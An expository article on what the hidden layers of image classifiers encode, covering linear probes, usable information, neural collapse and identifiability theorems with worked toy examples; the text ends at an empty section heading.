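# What the hidden layers of classifiers encode: class and concept information in learned features

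## Classes, concepts and what it means for a layer to encode them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as tabby cat, taxi or bus. Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, which compute the category through a series of intermediate steps called hidden layers. People choose the categories and supply the labelled pictures, but training determines what the hidden layers compute. Researchers have found parts that respond to faces in a network with no face category, and parts that respond to lamps in a network whose only categories were types of places.

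Saying that a network "encodes" faces or lamps can mean several different claims, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for another.

### From pixels to class scores

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical classifier of the period. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides 96 filters across the picture, each a grid of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then sets negative results to zero and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the grid coarser. The layer's output is 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers.

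The second layer does the same to those grids, and so on through five layers, until the picture has become 256 grids of 6 by 6. In the next two layers, every number depends on every number in the layer before. The final layer produces one score for each of the 1,000 classes. Networks of this design are called convolutional, and most of the early evidence about hidden layers comes from them. Transformers have since replaced them in many systems, but the vocabulary still applies.

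A *unit* is one channel of a hidden layer, meaning one filter and the grid of values it produces. Each value is an *activation*. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) displayed the fifth layer of a similar network as 256 small greyscale images, one for each unit. Each image had 13 by 13 cells, which corresponded to positions in the picture. When a face appeared in front of the webcam, unit 151 lit up in the cells where the face was. In the later layers, which have no spatial grid, a unit has a single activation for the whole picture. The *representation* of a picture at some layer is the vector of all that layer's activations, so each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per activation.

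To train the network, its designers first turn the class scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If *s*ₖ is the score of class *k*, its probability is

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

The cross-entropy loss for one picture is then −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 90% and 2.3 when *p* is 10%. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the loss to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, over many passes through the pictures.

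This procedure uses the label only at the output. It changes a weight in the second layer only to improve the final probabilities, and it sets no target activations for hidden units. Two networks with quite different hidden layers have the same loss if their outputs agree. Even so, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*, reported that hidden units trained this way come to represent important features of the task.

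### Classes and concepts

A *class* is one of the labels the network learns to output. A *concept* is any property of a picture that people can name. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of methods for finding concepts in networks, lists the usual visual kinds: colours (green), textures (striped), materials (wooden), parts (head, leg), objects (person) and properties of the whole scene (rainy). These divisions are rough. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), for example, groups materials with textures and has a separate category for regions and surfaces such as road and grass.

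Whether a concept is also a class depends on the training labels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied a network trained on scenes, with labels such as "airfield" and "runway" but no label for aeroplanes, so for that network an aeroplane is a concept but not a class. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled object pictures, has the labels "airliner" and "warplane", so a network trained on it has classes for aeroplanes.

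The last hidden layer of an accurate classifier must contain information about the class, since the class scores are computed from it. It must also contain some information about concepts that follow from the class. All huskies are furry, for example, so a layer that distinguishes huskies from buses has to contain some information about furriness. But other concepts, such as a car's colour or its position in the frame, vary within a class, and a network could in principle discard them without losing accuracy.

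### Present, decodable, used

The claim that a hidden layer encodes whether a thing is furry could mean that the information is *present*, so that the activations depend statistically on furriness. It could mean that furriness is *decodable*, meaning that a readout of a stated kind predicts it from the activations better than a stated baseline, such as always guessing the more common answer. Or it could mean that the network *uses* the information, so that removing or altering it would change the output. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the meanings of "representation" in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science in much the same way.

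The presence of information about a concept in a layer shows little by itself. The raw pixels already contain everything the picture can reveal about furriness, and no later layer can add to that, because each layer receives only the output of the previous one. But the information in pixels is in a form that is hard to use. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals carry the identity of the object in view but need a great deal of further processing before a simple readout could extract it. Similarly, an encrypted file contains information that is unusable without the key.

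What layers can do is put the information into a more convenient form. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) gives this a measure. If *Z* is the representation and *Y* the property of interest, the usable information is

*I*ᵤ(*Z*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *L*,

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* before anyone looks at the layer, and *L* is the cross-entropy loss of a small decoder network that predicts *Y* from *Z*. Unlike the total information, this quantity can rise from one layer to the next.

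Whether a layer counts as encoding a class also depends on the decoder. A decoder as powerful as the classifier itself could predict the class from the raw pixels, so we would learn nothing about the hidden layers from its success. Researchers therefore usually choose a weak decoder, most often a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen activations. If a linear probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form the probe cannot decode.

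A successful probe does not show whether the rest of the network uses the information the probe found. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite research on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. They also cite similar findings that language models can encode linguistic properties their task never required.

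Researchers can show that a system uses an internal state without knowing what that state represents. Baker and colleagues mention the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to moving dark spots and drives the frog's strike at prey. Its role in this behaviour has been clear for decades, but researchers still argue over exactly what it represents.

### A layer with two units

A made-up case small enough to check by hand shows how one of the claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a classifier has four classes and a hidden layer of two units, and every picture of a given class produces the same pair of activations.

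| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Furry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| Husky | 0 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Taxi | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

"Furry" was never a label, but it can be read from units 1 and 2 together. A threshold at 2.5 on their sum separates furry from not furry without error. No threshold on unit 1 alone can do this, because huskies and buses both give 0 there and only huskies are furry. The best one, at 2, gets three of the four classes right. Unit 2 alone can't separate tabbies from buses, so someone who inspected the units one at a time would have missed that the layer encodes "furry".

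Measuring usable information leads to the same conclusion. If the four classes are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about furriness, and a readout of the sum removes all of it. The best possible readout of unit 1 alone removes half a bit, because it is always correct when the activation is 3 or 1 but no better than chance when it is 0, which happens for half the pictures.

Now suppose the taxis are yellow and nothing else is. Whether "yellow" can be decoded then depends on which readout is allowed. The information is present, since taxis have their own pair of activations. But no weighted sum of the two units with a single threshold can separate taxis from the rest, because their point (1,1) is the average of the other three points. For any choice of weights, the taxis' sum is the average of the other three sums, so it can never be the highest or the lowest. A readout with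 two thresholds can identify the yellow things as those whose activations add up to between 1 and 2.5.

None of this shows that the network uses furriness. That depends on what comes after the layer. Write *a* and *b* for the two activations, and let the final layer compute these scores:

- tabby: 3*a* − 4.5
- husky: 3*b* − 4.5
- taxi: *a* − 0.5
- bus: 0

The highest score is the correct one for all four classes. A tabby picture, for instance, scores 4.5 for tabby, −4.5 for husky, 2.5 for taxi and 0 for bus, and softmax turns these scores into a probability of about 87% for tabby. No score combines the two units, so this network never calculates the sum that separates furry from not furry. Another network could have the same four pairs of activations, followed by a layer that adds the two units to split animals from vehicles first. A probe on the two-unit layer would give identical results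 for both networks.

The name is also uncertain, because in these four classes the furry things are exactly the things without wheels, so the activations fit both descriptions equally well. To choose between them, a researcher would need pictures of things with only one of the two properties, such as a hairless cat.

### How the question arose

AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up, but nobody could explain in detail how it worked. Zeiler and Fergus built a tool that traces a strong activation back to the pixels that caused it, and applied it to a network of similar design. Units in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied poses.

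Other groups soon reported units that respond to concepts missing from the training labels. Zhou and colleagues found units for lamps and people in a network trained only to classify scenes. Yosinski and colleagues found units for faces and text in a network trained on ImageNet, which has neither as a class. They proposed that such concepts are "useful partial information for making a later classification decision". This is plausible, but observing that a unit responds to faces does not test whether the response helps the network classify images.

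*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) gives a real example similar to the "furry" one. It ranks units by the weight that the final layer gives them for each class. For "Lakeland terrier", a breed of dog, units that respond to dogs' faces and to body fur were important. A large weight shows that a unit contributes to the class score, but the description "body fur" still depends on someone looking at the pictures that activate the unit most.

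*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave early reasons to distrust interpreting a unit by looking at the pictures that most strongly activate it. The paper collected such pictures for single units and for random weighted combinations of units, and both kinds of sets looked equally coherent. This suggests that a set of similar pictures is weak evidence that a unit is special, and that the information may belong to the layer as a whole.

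Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The most active unit in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. Covering part of a picture disturbs many units at once, so the test does not identify which units mattered, but it does show that a unit's activity is a poor guide to its importance.

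Linear probes became popular in the second half of the decade. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a rich catalogue of information present in activations. Other researchers matched units systematically to human concepts, looked for concepts in directions and sparse combinations of units, and reconstructed images from hidden layers. Theorists worked out what a well-trained classifier's features should contain, and experimenters changed the labels or the loss to see which features survived. Most of this work concerns what information is present or decodable. The most direct test of whether the network uses that information is ablation, switching off a unit or a direction and checking what the network can no longer do.

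## What theory says a trained classifier's features must contain

Some facts about a classifier's last hidden layer follow from the training objective alone. If a network has reached the lowest possible loss, it is sometimes possible to prove what its features look like without inspecting any real network. (Here, a picture's features are its representation in the last hidden layer.)

Two bodies of theory address this question, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. According to work on *neural collapse*, a fully trained classifier's features contain only the class, but work on *identifiability* concludes that they contain the factors that generated the picture, including some that vary within a class.

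### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after the network classifies every training picture correctly, because the loss can still fall. Raising the probability of the correct class from 90% to 99.9%, for example, cuts a picture's loss by a factor of about a hundred. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late period for three standard network designs on seven standard datasets. They found that four things happen together in the last hidden layer:

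- The features of all training pictures of a class move towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means spread out evenly. Measured from their common centre, they all lie at the same distance, and every pair forms the same angle.
- The final layer's weights for a class come to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
- The network comes to assign each picture to the class whose mean is nearest.

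To measure how far the features have collapsed, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, follow the original work and divide the spread within classes by the spread between them. If *h*(*x*) stands for the features of picture *x*, *μ*ₖ for the mean of its class *k*, and *μ* for the average of the class means, the ratio is

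average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *μ*ₖ‖² over pictures ÷ average of ‖*μ*ₖ − *μ*‖² over classes.

Suppose a layer has one unit, whose activation is 9 or 11 for pictures of one class and −9 or −11 for pictures of the other. The class means are 10 and −10, the variance within classes is 1, and the variance between them is 100, so the ratio is 0.01. If more training moves the activations to ±9.9 and ±10.1, the ratio falls to 0.0001. Multiplying every activation by ten would not change the ratio.

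The angle between class means follows from a short calculation. Take *C* class means, measure them from their centre and scale them all to length 1. They sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. That squared length is also *C* (each vector multiplied by itself) plus *C*(*C* − 1) times the cosine that all pairs share. The cosine must therefore be

−1/(*C* − 1).

No arrangement can have all the pairs further apart, since a more negative cosine would give the sum of the vectors a negative squared length. Two classes sit at opposite ends of a line, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four at the corners of a tetrahedron. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the cosine is about −0.001, so any two means are almost at right angles. Because the vectors sum to zero, each one is minus the sum of the others, and together they span only *C* − 1 dimensions.

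In a fully collapsed layer, the features encode a concept only if the class determines it. A linear readout can split the class points into any two groups, so it can decode "furry" if each class is either entirely furry or entirely not. It can't decode a concept that varies within a class from the features of the training pictures, because red buses and white buses all sit at the same point. Similarity between classes is also lost, since huskies are no closer to tabbies than to buses.

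The made-up layer of tabbies, huskies, taxis and buses also had one point per class, but its four points lay in a plane instead of at the corners of a tetrahedron, so no linear readout could pick out the yellow taxis.

### Proofs that leave out the pictures

Hui and colleagues point out that a network can have exactly the same decision boundaries without collapsing, so accuracy does not require collapse. Theorists have therefore tried to explain why training favours the collapsed arrangement. Most of their proofs use a drastic simplification called the unconstrained features model.

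The model drops all the layers that turn pixels into features. Instead, it treats the features of each training picture as numbers that the optimiser can set freely. In a common version, the quantity to minimise is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ loss(*W**h*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + *a*‖*W*‖² + *b* Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ‖²,

where *h*ᵢ is the feature vector of picture *i*, *y*ᵢ is its label and *W* is the final layer's weight matrix. The last two terms penalise large values, much as weight decay does in real training by pulling the weights towards zero.

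For any fixed *W*, the terms that involve *h*ᵢ form a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point. That point depends only on the picture's label, so two pictures with the same label must end up with the same features. This short argument proves the collapse within classes. But because of the simplification, the pixels appear nowhere in the formula, and the result would be the same for photographs of dogs and for random noise with random labels. In *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) likewise object that the model cannot reflect the properties of the input data and that it departs from how real networks train.

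Newer proofs track the network's actual weights during training. Sakamoto and Sato analyse gradient descent with weight decay, using a squared loss instead of cross-entropy and some restrictive conditions on the network's shape and starting weights. They show that the training loss falls below a small target *ε* within about (1/*η*) log(1/*ε*) steps, where *η* is the step size. Shrinking the spread of features within each class to a similar level takes about (1/*λη*) log(1/*ε*) steps, where *λ* is the strength of the weight decay, which is roughly a hundred times as long when *λ* = 0.01. A network can therefore fit its training data long before its features collapse. In experiments on handwritten digits, stronger weight decay made the collapse happen sooner.

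### Recovering the factors behind a picture

Identifiability theory assumes that a limited number of latent factors, such as an object's size, position and colour, generate each picture. The factors are identifiable if every network with the lowest possible loss has features that are a simple function of them. When that function is linear and loses no information, a linear probe can recover every factor.

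Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove a result of this kind for ordinary classification. They assume the following:

- Each class *k* has a vector *v*ₖ of length 1 in *d* dimensions, and the differences between these vectors span the whole space. This takes at least *d* + 1 classes.
- All classes are equally common.
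- The factors of a picture form a point *z* on the unit sphere. Points of class *k* cluster around *v*ₖ, with a density proportional to exp(*κ* *v*ₖ·*z*). A larger *κ* means a tighter cluster.
- A continuous function *g* turns the factors into a picture, *x* = *g*(*z*), and never turns two different points into the same picture.

The network is a continuous encoder *f* with *d* output features, followed by a linear classifier. If the encoder and classifier together reach the lowest possible cross-entropy, averaged over all the data the process can generate, then the features *h*(*z*) = *f*(*g*(*z*)) are a linear function of *z*.

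The proof uses the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The clusters overlap, so a picture with factors *z* has some true probability of belonging to each class. By Bayes' rule, the log odds between classes *j* and *k* are *κ*(*v*ⱼ − *v*ₖ)·*z*. The network's log odds are *β*(*w*ⱼ − *w*ₖ)·*h*(*z*), where the *w*'s are the classifier's weight vectors and *β* is a learned scale. At the optimum the two are equal for every *z* and every pair of classes. For each pair, *h*(*z*) therefore determines one linear function of *z*, and *d* + 1 suitable classes give *d* independent functions, enough to determine *z* completely.

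The features recover where a picture lies within its class, even though the labels only name the class. The extra information comes from uncertainty about the label. Of two pictures labelled *j*, the one closer to class *k* had the higher probability of being labelled *k*, and an optimal network has to reproduce that difference in probability.

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew factors from the process above, passed them through a fixed, invertible network to make the inputs, and trained a classifier on 1,000 samples. They fitted a linear map from the features back to the true factors and recorded *R*², the share of the factors' variance that the map explained on new data. With 5 latent dimensions, 100 classes and *κ* = 10, *R*² was 99.8%. It fell to 97.2% with 10 dimensions and 82.1% with 20. Using only 10 classes in 5 dimensions lowered it to 97.5%.

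*R*² fell most when the classes were concentrated more tightly, to 65.5% at *κ* = 50. The theorem holds for every *κ*, so the drop reflects the gap between the ideal optimum and what training on a finite sample achieved. The paper tentatively attributes a similar drop in a related experiment to samples clustering around the class centres.

Crowding could cause this. If two classes have vectors 30 degrees apart, a picture at the centre of one is about 4 times as likely to belong to that class as to the other when *κ* is 10, but about 800 times as likely when *κ* is 50. In the second case, a training set of 1,000 samples contains almost no labels from which to learn how close a picture is to the neighbouring class.

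The assumptions about the shape of the data are also strong. Replacing the clusters on the sphere with normal distributions hardly changed *R*² (99.6%), but Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, reduced it to 85.4%. The paper also acknowledges that some factors do not fit the sphere at all. An object's orientation is one, because the possible rotations form a space of a different shape.

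### What the labels guarantee

Reizinger's theorem requires the layer to have exactly as many dimensions as there are factors, and every factor to affect the label. Real classifiers rarely meet either condition. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, remove both. They let the number of factors, *n*, differ from the number of units in the layer, *m*, and assume that the true class probabilities are softmax(*W*\**z*), where *W*\* has a row for each class and a column for each factor. Adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax, so they subtract the average row of *W*\* from each of its rows. The rank of the resulting matrix, *n*′, is the number of independent combinations of factors that the class probabilities depend on.

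If the layer has at least *n*′ units, every optimal network has features of the form

*h*(*z*) = *Az* + *ν*(*z*), with *UA* = *W*\*,

where *U* is the final layer's weight matrix. The part *Az* contains exactly the *n*′ combinations that matter for the label, in linear form. The part *ν*(*z*) has no effect on the scores, because *U* multiplies it to zero. It might contain other factors in any form, or it might be zero, without any change in the loss.

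For example, let *s* describe an object's shape, from −1 for round to 1 for square, and let *r* describe its colour, from −1 for blue to 1 for red. Suppose the two classes, "square" and "round", have true scores 2*s* and −2*s*. The log-odds between them are 4*s*, so *n*′ is 1, and the theorem guarantees that every optimal network encodes shape.

A classifier can reach the lowest possible loss whether or not its features encode colour. Consider three networks whose last hidden layers have two units each, with activations (*s*, 0), (*s*, *r*) and (*s*, *r*²). If the output layer gives the first unit weights of 2 and −2 and the second unit weights of 0, the probabilities are exactly right, so all three networks have the lowest possible loss. Yet the first hidden layer contains no information about colour, a linear probe can decode colour perfectly from the second, and no readout of the third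 can tell red from blue, because *r* and −*r* have the same square.

Now suppose the labels depend on both factors, through three classes: "tile" with score 2*s*, "poppy" with score 2*r*, and "marble" with score −2*s* − 2*r*. A picture with *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.5 has scores of 2, 1 and −3, which give probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. An optimal network has to match the differences between these scores. Tile minus poppy is 2*s* − 2*r* = 1, and tile minus marble is 4*s* + 2*r* = 5. The only solution is *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, so the layer must contain both factors. No single unit has to encode either factor alone. For example, the activations could be *s* + *r* and *s* − *r*, and a linear probe would still recover shape and colour.

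The labels can depend on both factors even if the features don't encode each one separately. With only two classes, scored 2*s* + 2*r* and −2*s* − 2*r*, both factors affect the label, but the theorem guarantees only that the features encode their sum, so a red circle and a blue square could have identical features.

However many factors the pictures have and however wide the layer is, *C* classes can guarantee at most *C* − 1 dimensions. This is because the *C* rows of *W*\* sum to zero after Zhou and Klindt's subtraction, so each row follows from the others and the rank is at most *C* − 1. The limit is one dimension for a classifier of cats and dogs, and 999 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The same limit appears in Reizinger's theorem, which requires *d* + 1 classes, and in the fact that collapsed class means span *C* − 1 dimensions.

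### Narrow layers and single units

A layer with fewer than *n*′ units cannot represent all the label-relevant combinations linearly. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best code is then nonlinear, apart from special cases. A linear map into so few units sends some change in the factors to zero, so the network's probabilities stay fixed under that change while the true ones vary. They show that a linear code could be optimal only if the final layer gave every class the same score, and such a network is easy to improve on.

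In their simulation, 64 classes depended on 8 combinations of factors, and the layer had between 2 and 10 units. With fewer than 8 units, a nonlinear encoder always came closer to the true probabilities than a linear one. With 8 or more, both were nearly perfect. A linear probe can therefore miss a factor that the network uses in a narrow layer.

When the layer is wide enough, the matrix *A* can still mix the factors in any way that preserves the label-relevant information, so the theorem does not imply that single units correspond to single concepts. Zhou and Klindt prove this correspondence under further conditions. The layer must have exactly as many units as there are factors, and every factor must affect the labels. Factors and activations can't be negative. Within each class, the factors must be independent and exponentially distributed, and their total entropy must be the same in every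 class. Among networks with the lowest loss and a given total variance within classes, training must also select the one with the smallest average squared activation.

The last condition separates the factors. If one unit adds two positive quantities *a* and *b*, its squared activation is *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. Putting them in separate units avoids the 2*ab* term.

In simulations with five factors, the result depended heavily on the details of training. The score was the average correlation between each factor and its matching unit. Without weight decay, only 3 of 10 runs reached 0.90 within a million updates. With a weight decay of 0.03, all 10 did, and the average was 0.994. Allowing negative activations made little difference with weight decay (0.968), but when the factors were negative half the time, the score fell to 0.049. Many real properties, such as horizontal position, have no natural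 zero, so it is unclear how often the result applies to classifiers of photographs.

Zhou and Klindt's other route to single factors assumes sparsity, so that only a few factors are active in any one picture. Suppose three factors push the activations of two units in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (2, 2) could come from the third factor alone or from the first two together. If only one factor can be active at a time, it must be the third. More generally, if at most *k* factors are active, and any two such sets of factor values give different label-relevant combinations, then the layer contains enough information to recover all the factors, even when there are more factors than units.

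They tested this with 16 factors and labels that depended on 8 combinations of them. An ordinary linear readout explained only about half of the variance, while a sparse readout that was given the true mixing recovered the factors almost perfectly. Learning the dictionary of directions from the activations alone was harder. With one active factor per example, the recovered factors had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones, but this fell notably with two or three. This gives some theoretical support to sparse autoencoders, which learn such a dictionary from real networks.

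The true factors behind photographs are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt could only test real networks indirectly. If two networks recover the same factors in single units, their most interpretable units should resemble each other. In all twelve comparisons among four vision networks, units with higher automatic interpretability scores tended to have closer matches in the other network. The same comparison between neurons in two macaques gave weak correlations (0.16 and 0.14) that were not statistically significant. The result for the networks could also arise because common visual patterns are easier both to interpret and to match.

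### Do the two theories conflict?

Under neural collapse, features lose the differences between examples of the same class, while under identifiability they keep those that bear on the label. Both results describe networks at the lowest possible loss, but the definition of that loss differs between them.

| | Proofs of collapse with unconstrained features | Identifiability theorems |
|---|---|---|
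| Loss to minimise | Average over a fixed set of training pictures, plus a penalty on large values | Expected value over all pictures the process can generate |
| Labels | One known label for each picture | Uncertain, because classes overlap |
| Features | Free to take any value | A continuous function of the picture |
| Optimum | One point per class | A linear function of the label-relevant factors |

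For example, if the classes are "square" and "round", a slightly square object with *s* = 0.25 has log-odds of 1, or a 73% probability of the label "square". Over many draws of the label, a network that outputs 73% has an average loss of 0.58, while one that outputs 99% has an average loss of 1.25. The accurate probability therefore gives a lower population loss, and to output it, the network needs features that distinguish this object from a perfect square.

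But a training set usually contains each picture once, with one label. If that label is "square", the loss is 0.31 for an output of 73% and 0.01 for an output of 99%. Fitting the training set to zero error therefore pushes the output for the borderline object towards the same certainty as the output for the perfect square, which removes the reason to represent them differently.

The theorems are therefore compatible. Each describes an extreme case, and real classifiers lie somewhere in between. Most photographs of buses are hard to mistake for anything else, so the overlap between classes that identifiability relies on can be slight. But a network also processes pictures it never trained on, and proofs about the training set do not determine the features of those pictures.

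Hui and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet18, on the ten classes of small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset and found that its features collapsed on the training pictures but not on the test pictures. They argue that perfect collapse on new pictures, with every picture landing on the point of its most probable class, is practically impossible. It would have to hold for training sets of any size, so ten training examples would be enough to produce the best possible classifier. In their experiments, larger training sets made the features of test pictures cluster more tightly and those of training pictures less tightly.

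In AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), researchers from the original project report that collapse does occur on test data, "but at a much slower rate". Their disagreement with Hui and colleagues is partly about definitions, because Hui and colleagues count it as collapse only if the spread within classes vanishes with enough training on a fixed dataset. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) concludes that features inspected in networks and in the visual cortex do not support the hypothesis at all. That conclusion is too broad for training images, because Hui and colleagues reproduced the collapse on them in most of their experiments, although one family of networks kept noticeable variation within classes.

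Some of the tightening carries over to new pictures. Sakamoto and Sato prove a bound on the difference between the spread of features in the training set and in the whole population. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training pictures per class. In their experiment on handwritten digits, the features of unseen digits drew closer together as training continued and test accuracy rose, but accuracy was only 88% when the features of the training digits had collapsed.

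Whether features collapse also depends on how often training repeats each picture. A network that sees each picture at most once cannot fit individual labels perfectly, so its training resembles minimising the population loss in the identifiability theorems. Hui and colleagues note that such networks do not collapse, yet can be as accurate as those that do. They also found that in some cases stronger collapse made the features less useful for a new task, as expected if collapse erases differences within classes. Tests for colour or position in a last hidden layer should therefore use new pictures, because results on the training pictures may understate what the layer encodes.

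An older theory, the information bottleneck, also holds that training discards what the label does not require. In this theory, a good representation *Z* of an input *X* with label *Y* minimises *I*(*Z*; *X*) − *β* *I*(*Z*; *Y*), where *I* is the information that one variable gives about another and *β* weights the information about the label. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first fit the labels and then compress, losing information about the input while keeping what they need for the label. Saxe and colleagues countered that the compression depended on the activation function and did not occur in networks that set negative values to zero. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this result to poor estimates of the information. Estimation is a serious problem because *I*(*Z*; *X*) can be infinite in a network with continuous activations and no randomness, so a finite result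 depends on how researchers round the activations or how much noise they add. Goldfeld and colleagues argued that the measurements had detected a geometric change, the clustering of the features. Sakamoto and Sato make the connection between clustering and compression precise by showing that, with added noise of variance *σ*², the information about the input beyond the label is at most the suitably scaled spread within classes divided by 2*σ*². Collapse therefore implies compression, but only relative to a chosen noise level, since the same features retain more information about the input when the noise is smaller.

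## How class information builds up from layer to layer

Theories of collapse and identifiability describe the last hidden layer, where a linear classifier must be able to separate the classes. The training objective doesn't require this of earlier layers. In most networks, however, the class becomes easier to decode with each layer, and the improvement is surprisingly steady.

### Probing every layer

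The usual way to measure this is with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed as a general tool for inspecting networks. The method has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run labelled pictures through it and record the activations *h* of one layer.
3. Fit a new classifier, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), that predicts the labels from these activations. Only *W* and *b* change.
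4. Measure how often the new classifier is wrong on pictures it did not train on.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 for every layer gives a profile of the network. Fitting a linear classifier is a convex problem, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a high error is unlikely to come from the optimisation.

The main practical difficulty is size. Early layers can have millions of activations per picture, enough for a probe to memorise its training labels. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they therefore pooled each channel over all its positions, which left one number per channel. ResNet-50 consists largely of 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input. The probes' error on held-out pictures fell as follows:

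| Place in the network | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 94% falling to 88% |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 87% falling to 76% |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 77% falling to 51% |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 41% falling to 31% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give an error of 99.9%. The error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one percentage point.

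Some of this improvement may come from later blocks having more channels, which give the probe more numbers to work with. But that can't explain all of it, because blocks 8 to 13 all have 1,024 channels and the error still fell by 26 points between them. The figure for the input is the least informative. If the pixels were pooled in the same way, that probe had only three numbers per picture, one for each colour.

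A second experiment shows why probe results need a baseline. Alain and Bengio put probes throughout a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, before training the network. Probe error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers even with random weights, and most of the gain came at the first step that sets negative values to zero. Each random unit computes a different nonlinear function of the pixels, and a probe can often find a useful weighted sum of many such functions. A low probe error therefore doesn't show that training organised the layer around the classes. The natural way to test for that is to compare the error with that of the same probe on the same layer of an untrained network.

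Probes can also reveal layers that do nothing. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network for the same digits, with a shortcut that carried the input past the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the skipped half, something the training loss alone did not reveal.

### Less information, but easier to use

The falling error seems to conflict with a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If *Z* is computed from *Y* alone, then for any variable *X*,

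*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is mutual information. Let *X* be the label, *Y* the activations of one layer and *Z* those of the next. The later layer can't contain more information about the label than the earlier one, however well the network is trained.

A small example shows how a layer can lose information and still be easier for a linear probe to read. Suppose a picture has two pixels, *a* and *b*, each independently equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is whether they differ. The pixels determine the label, so they contain one bit of information about it. Yet the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives every picture a 50% chance of "different", which is no better than ignoring the pixels.

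If we now add a hidden layer with two units, max(0, *a* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *a*), their sum is 1 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match, so a linear probe can predict the label almost perfectly. The layer still has one bit of information about the label, but its total information about the picture has dropped from 2 bits to 1.5, because two black pixels and two white pixels now give the same activations. The label information that a linear probe can use has risen from 0 bits to 1.

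Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information for any set *V* of permitted predictors, not just the small decoder networks described earlier. The information about *Y* that a reader limited to *V* can get from *X* is

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*),

where *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in *V* can reach without seeing *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest it can reach with *X*.

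If *V* contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information, which can't increase with depth. With a smaller *V*, the measured information can increase with depth, as in the two-pixel example.

When *V* contains only linear softmax classifiers, a linear probe estimates this quantity. When *V* contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, the quantity is proportional to *R*², which Reizinger and colleagues use to test whether features recover latent factors. The definition also avoids much of the difficulty with estimation that arose in the information bottleneck debate. Xu and colleagues prove that for simple sets of predictors, the estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

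### How tightly classes cluster at each depth

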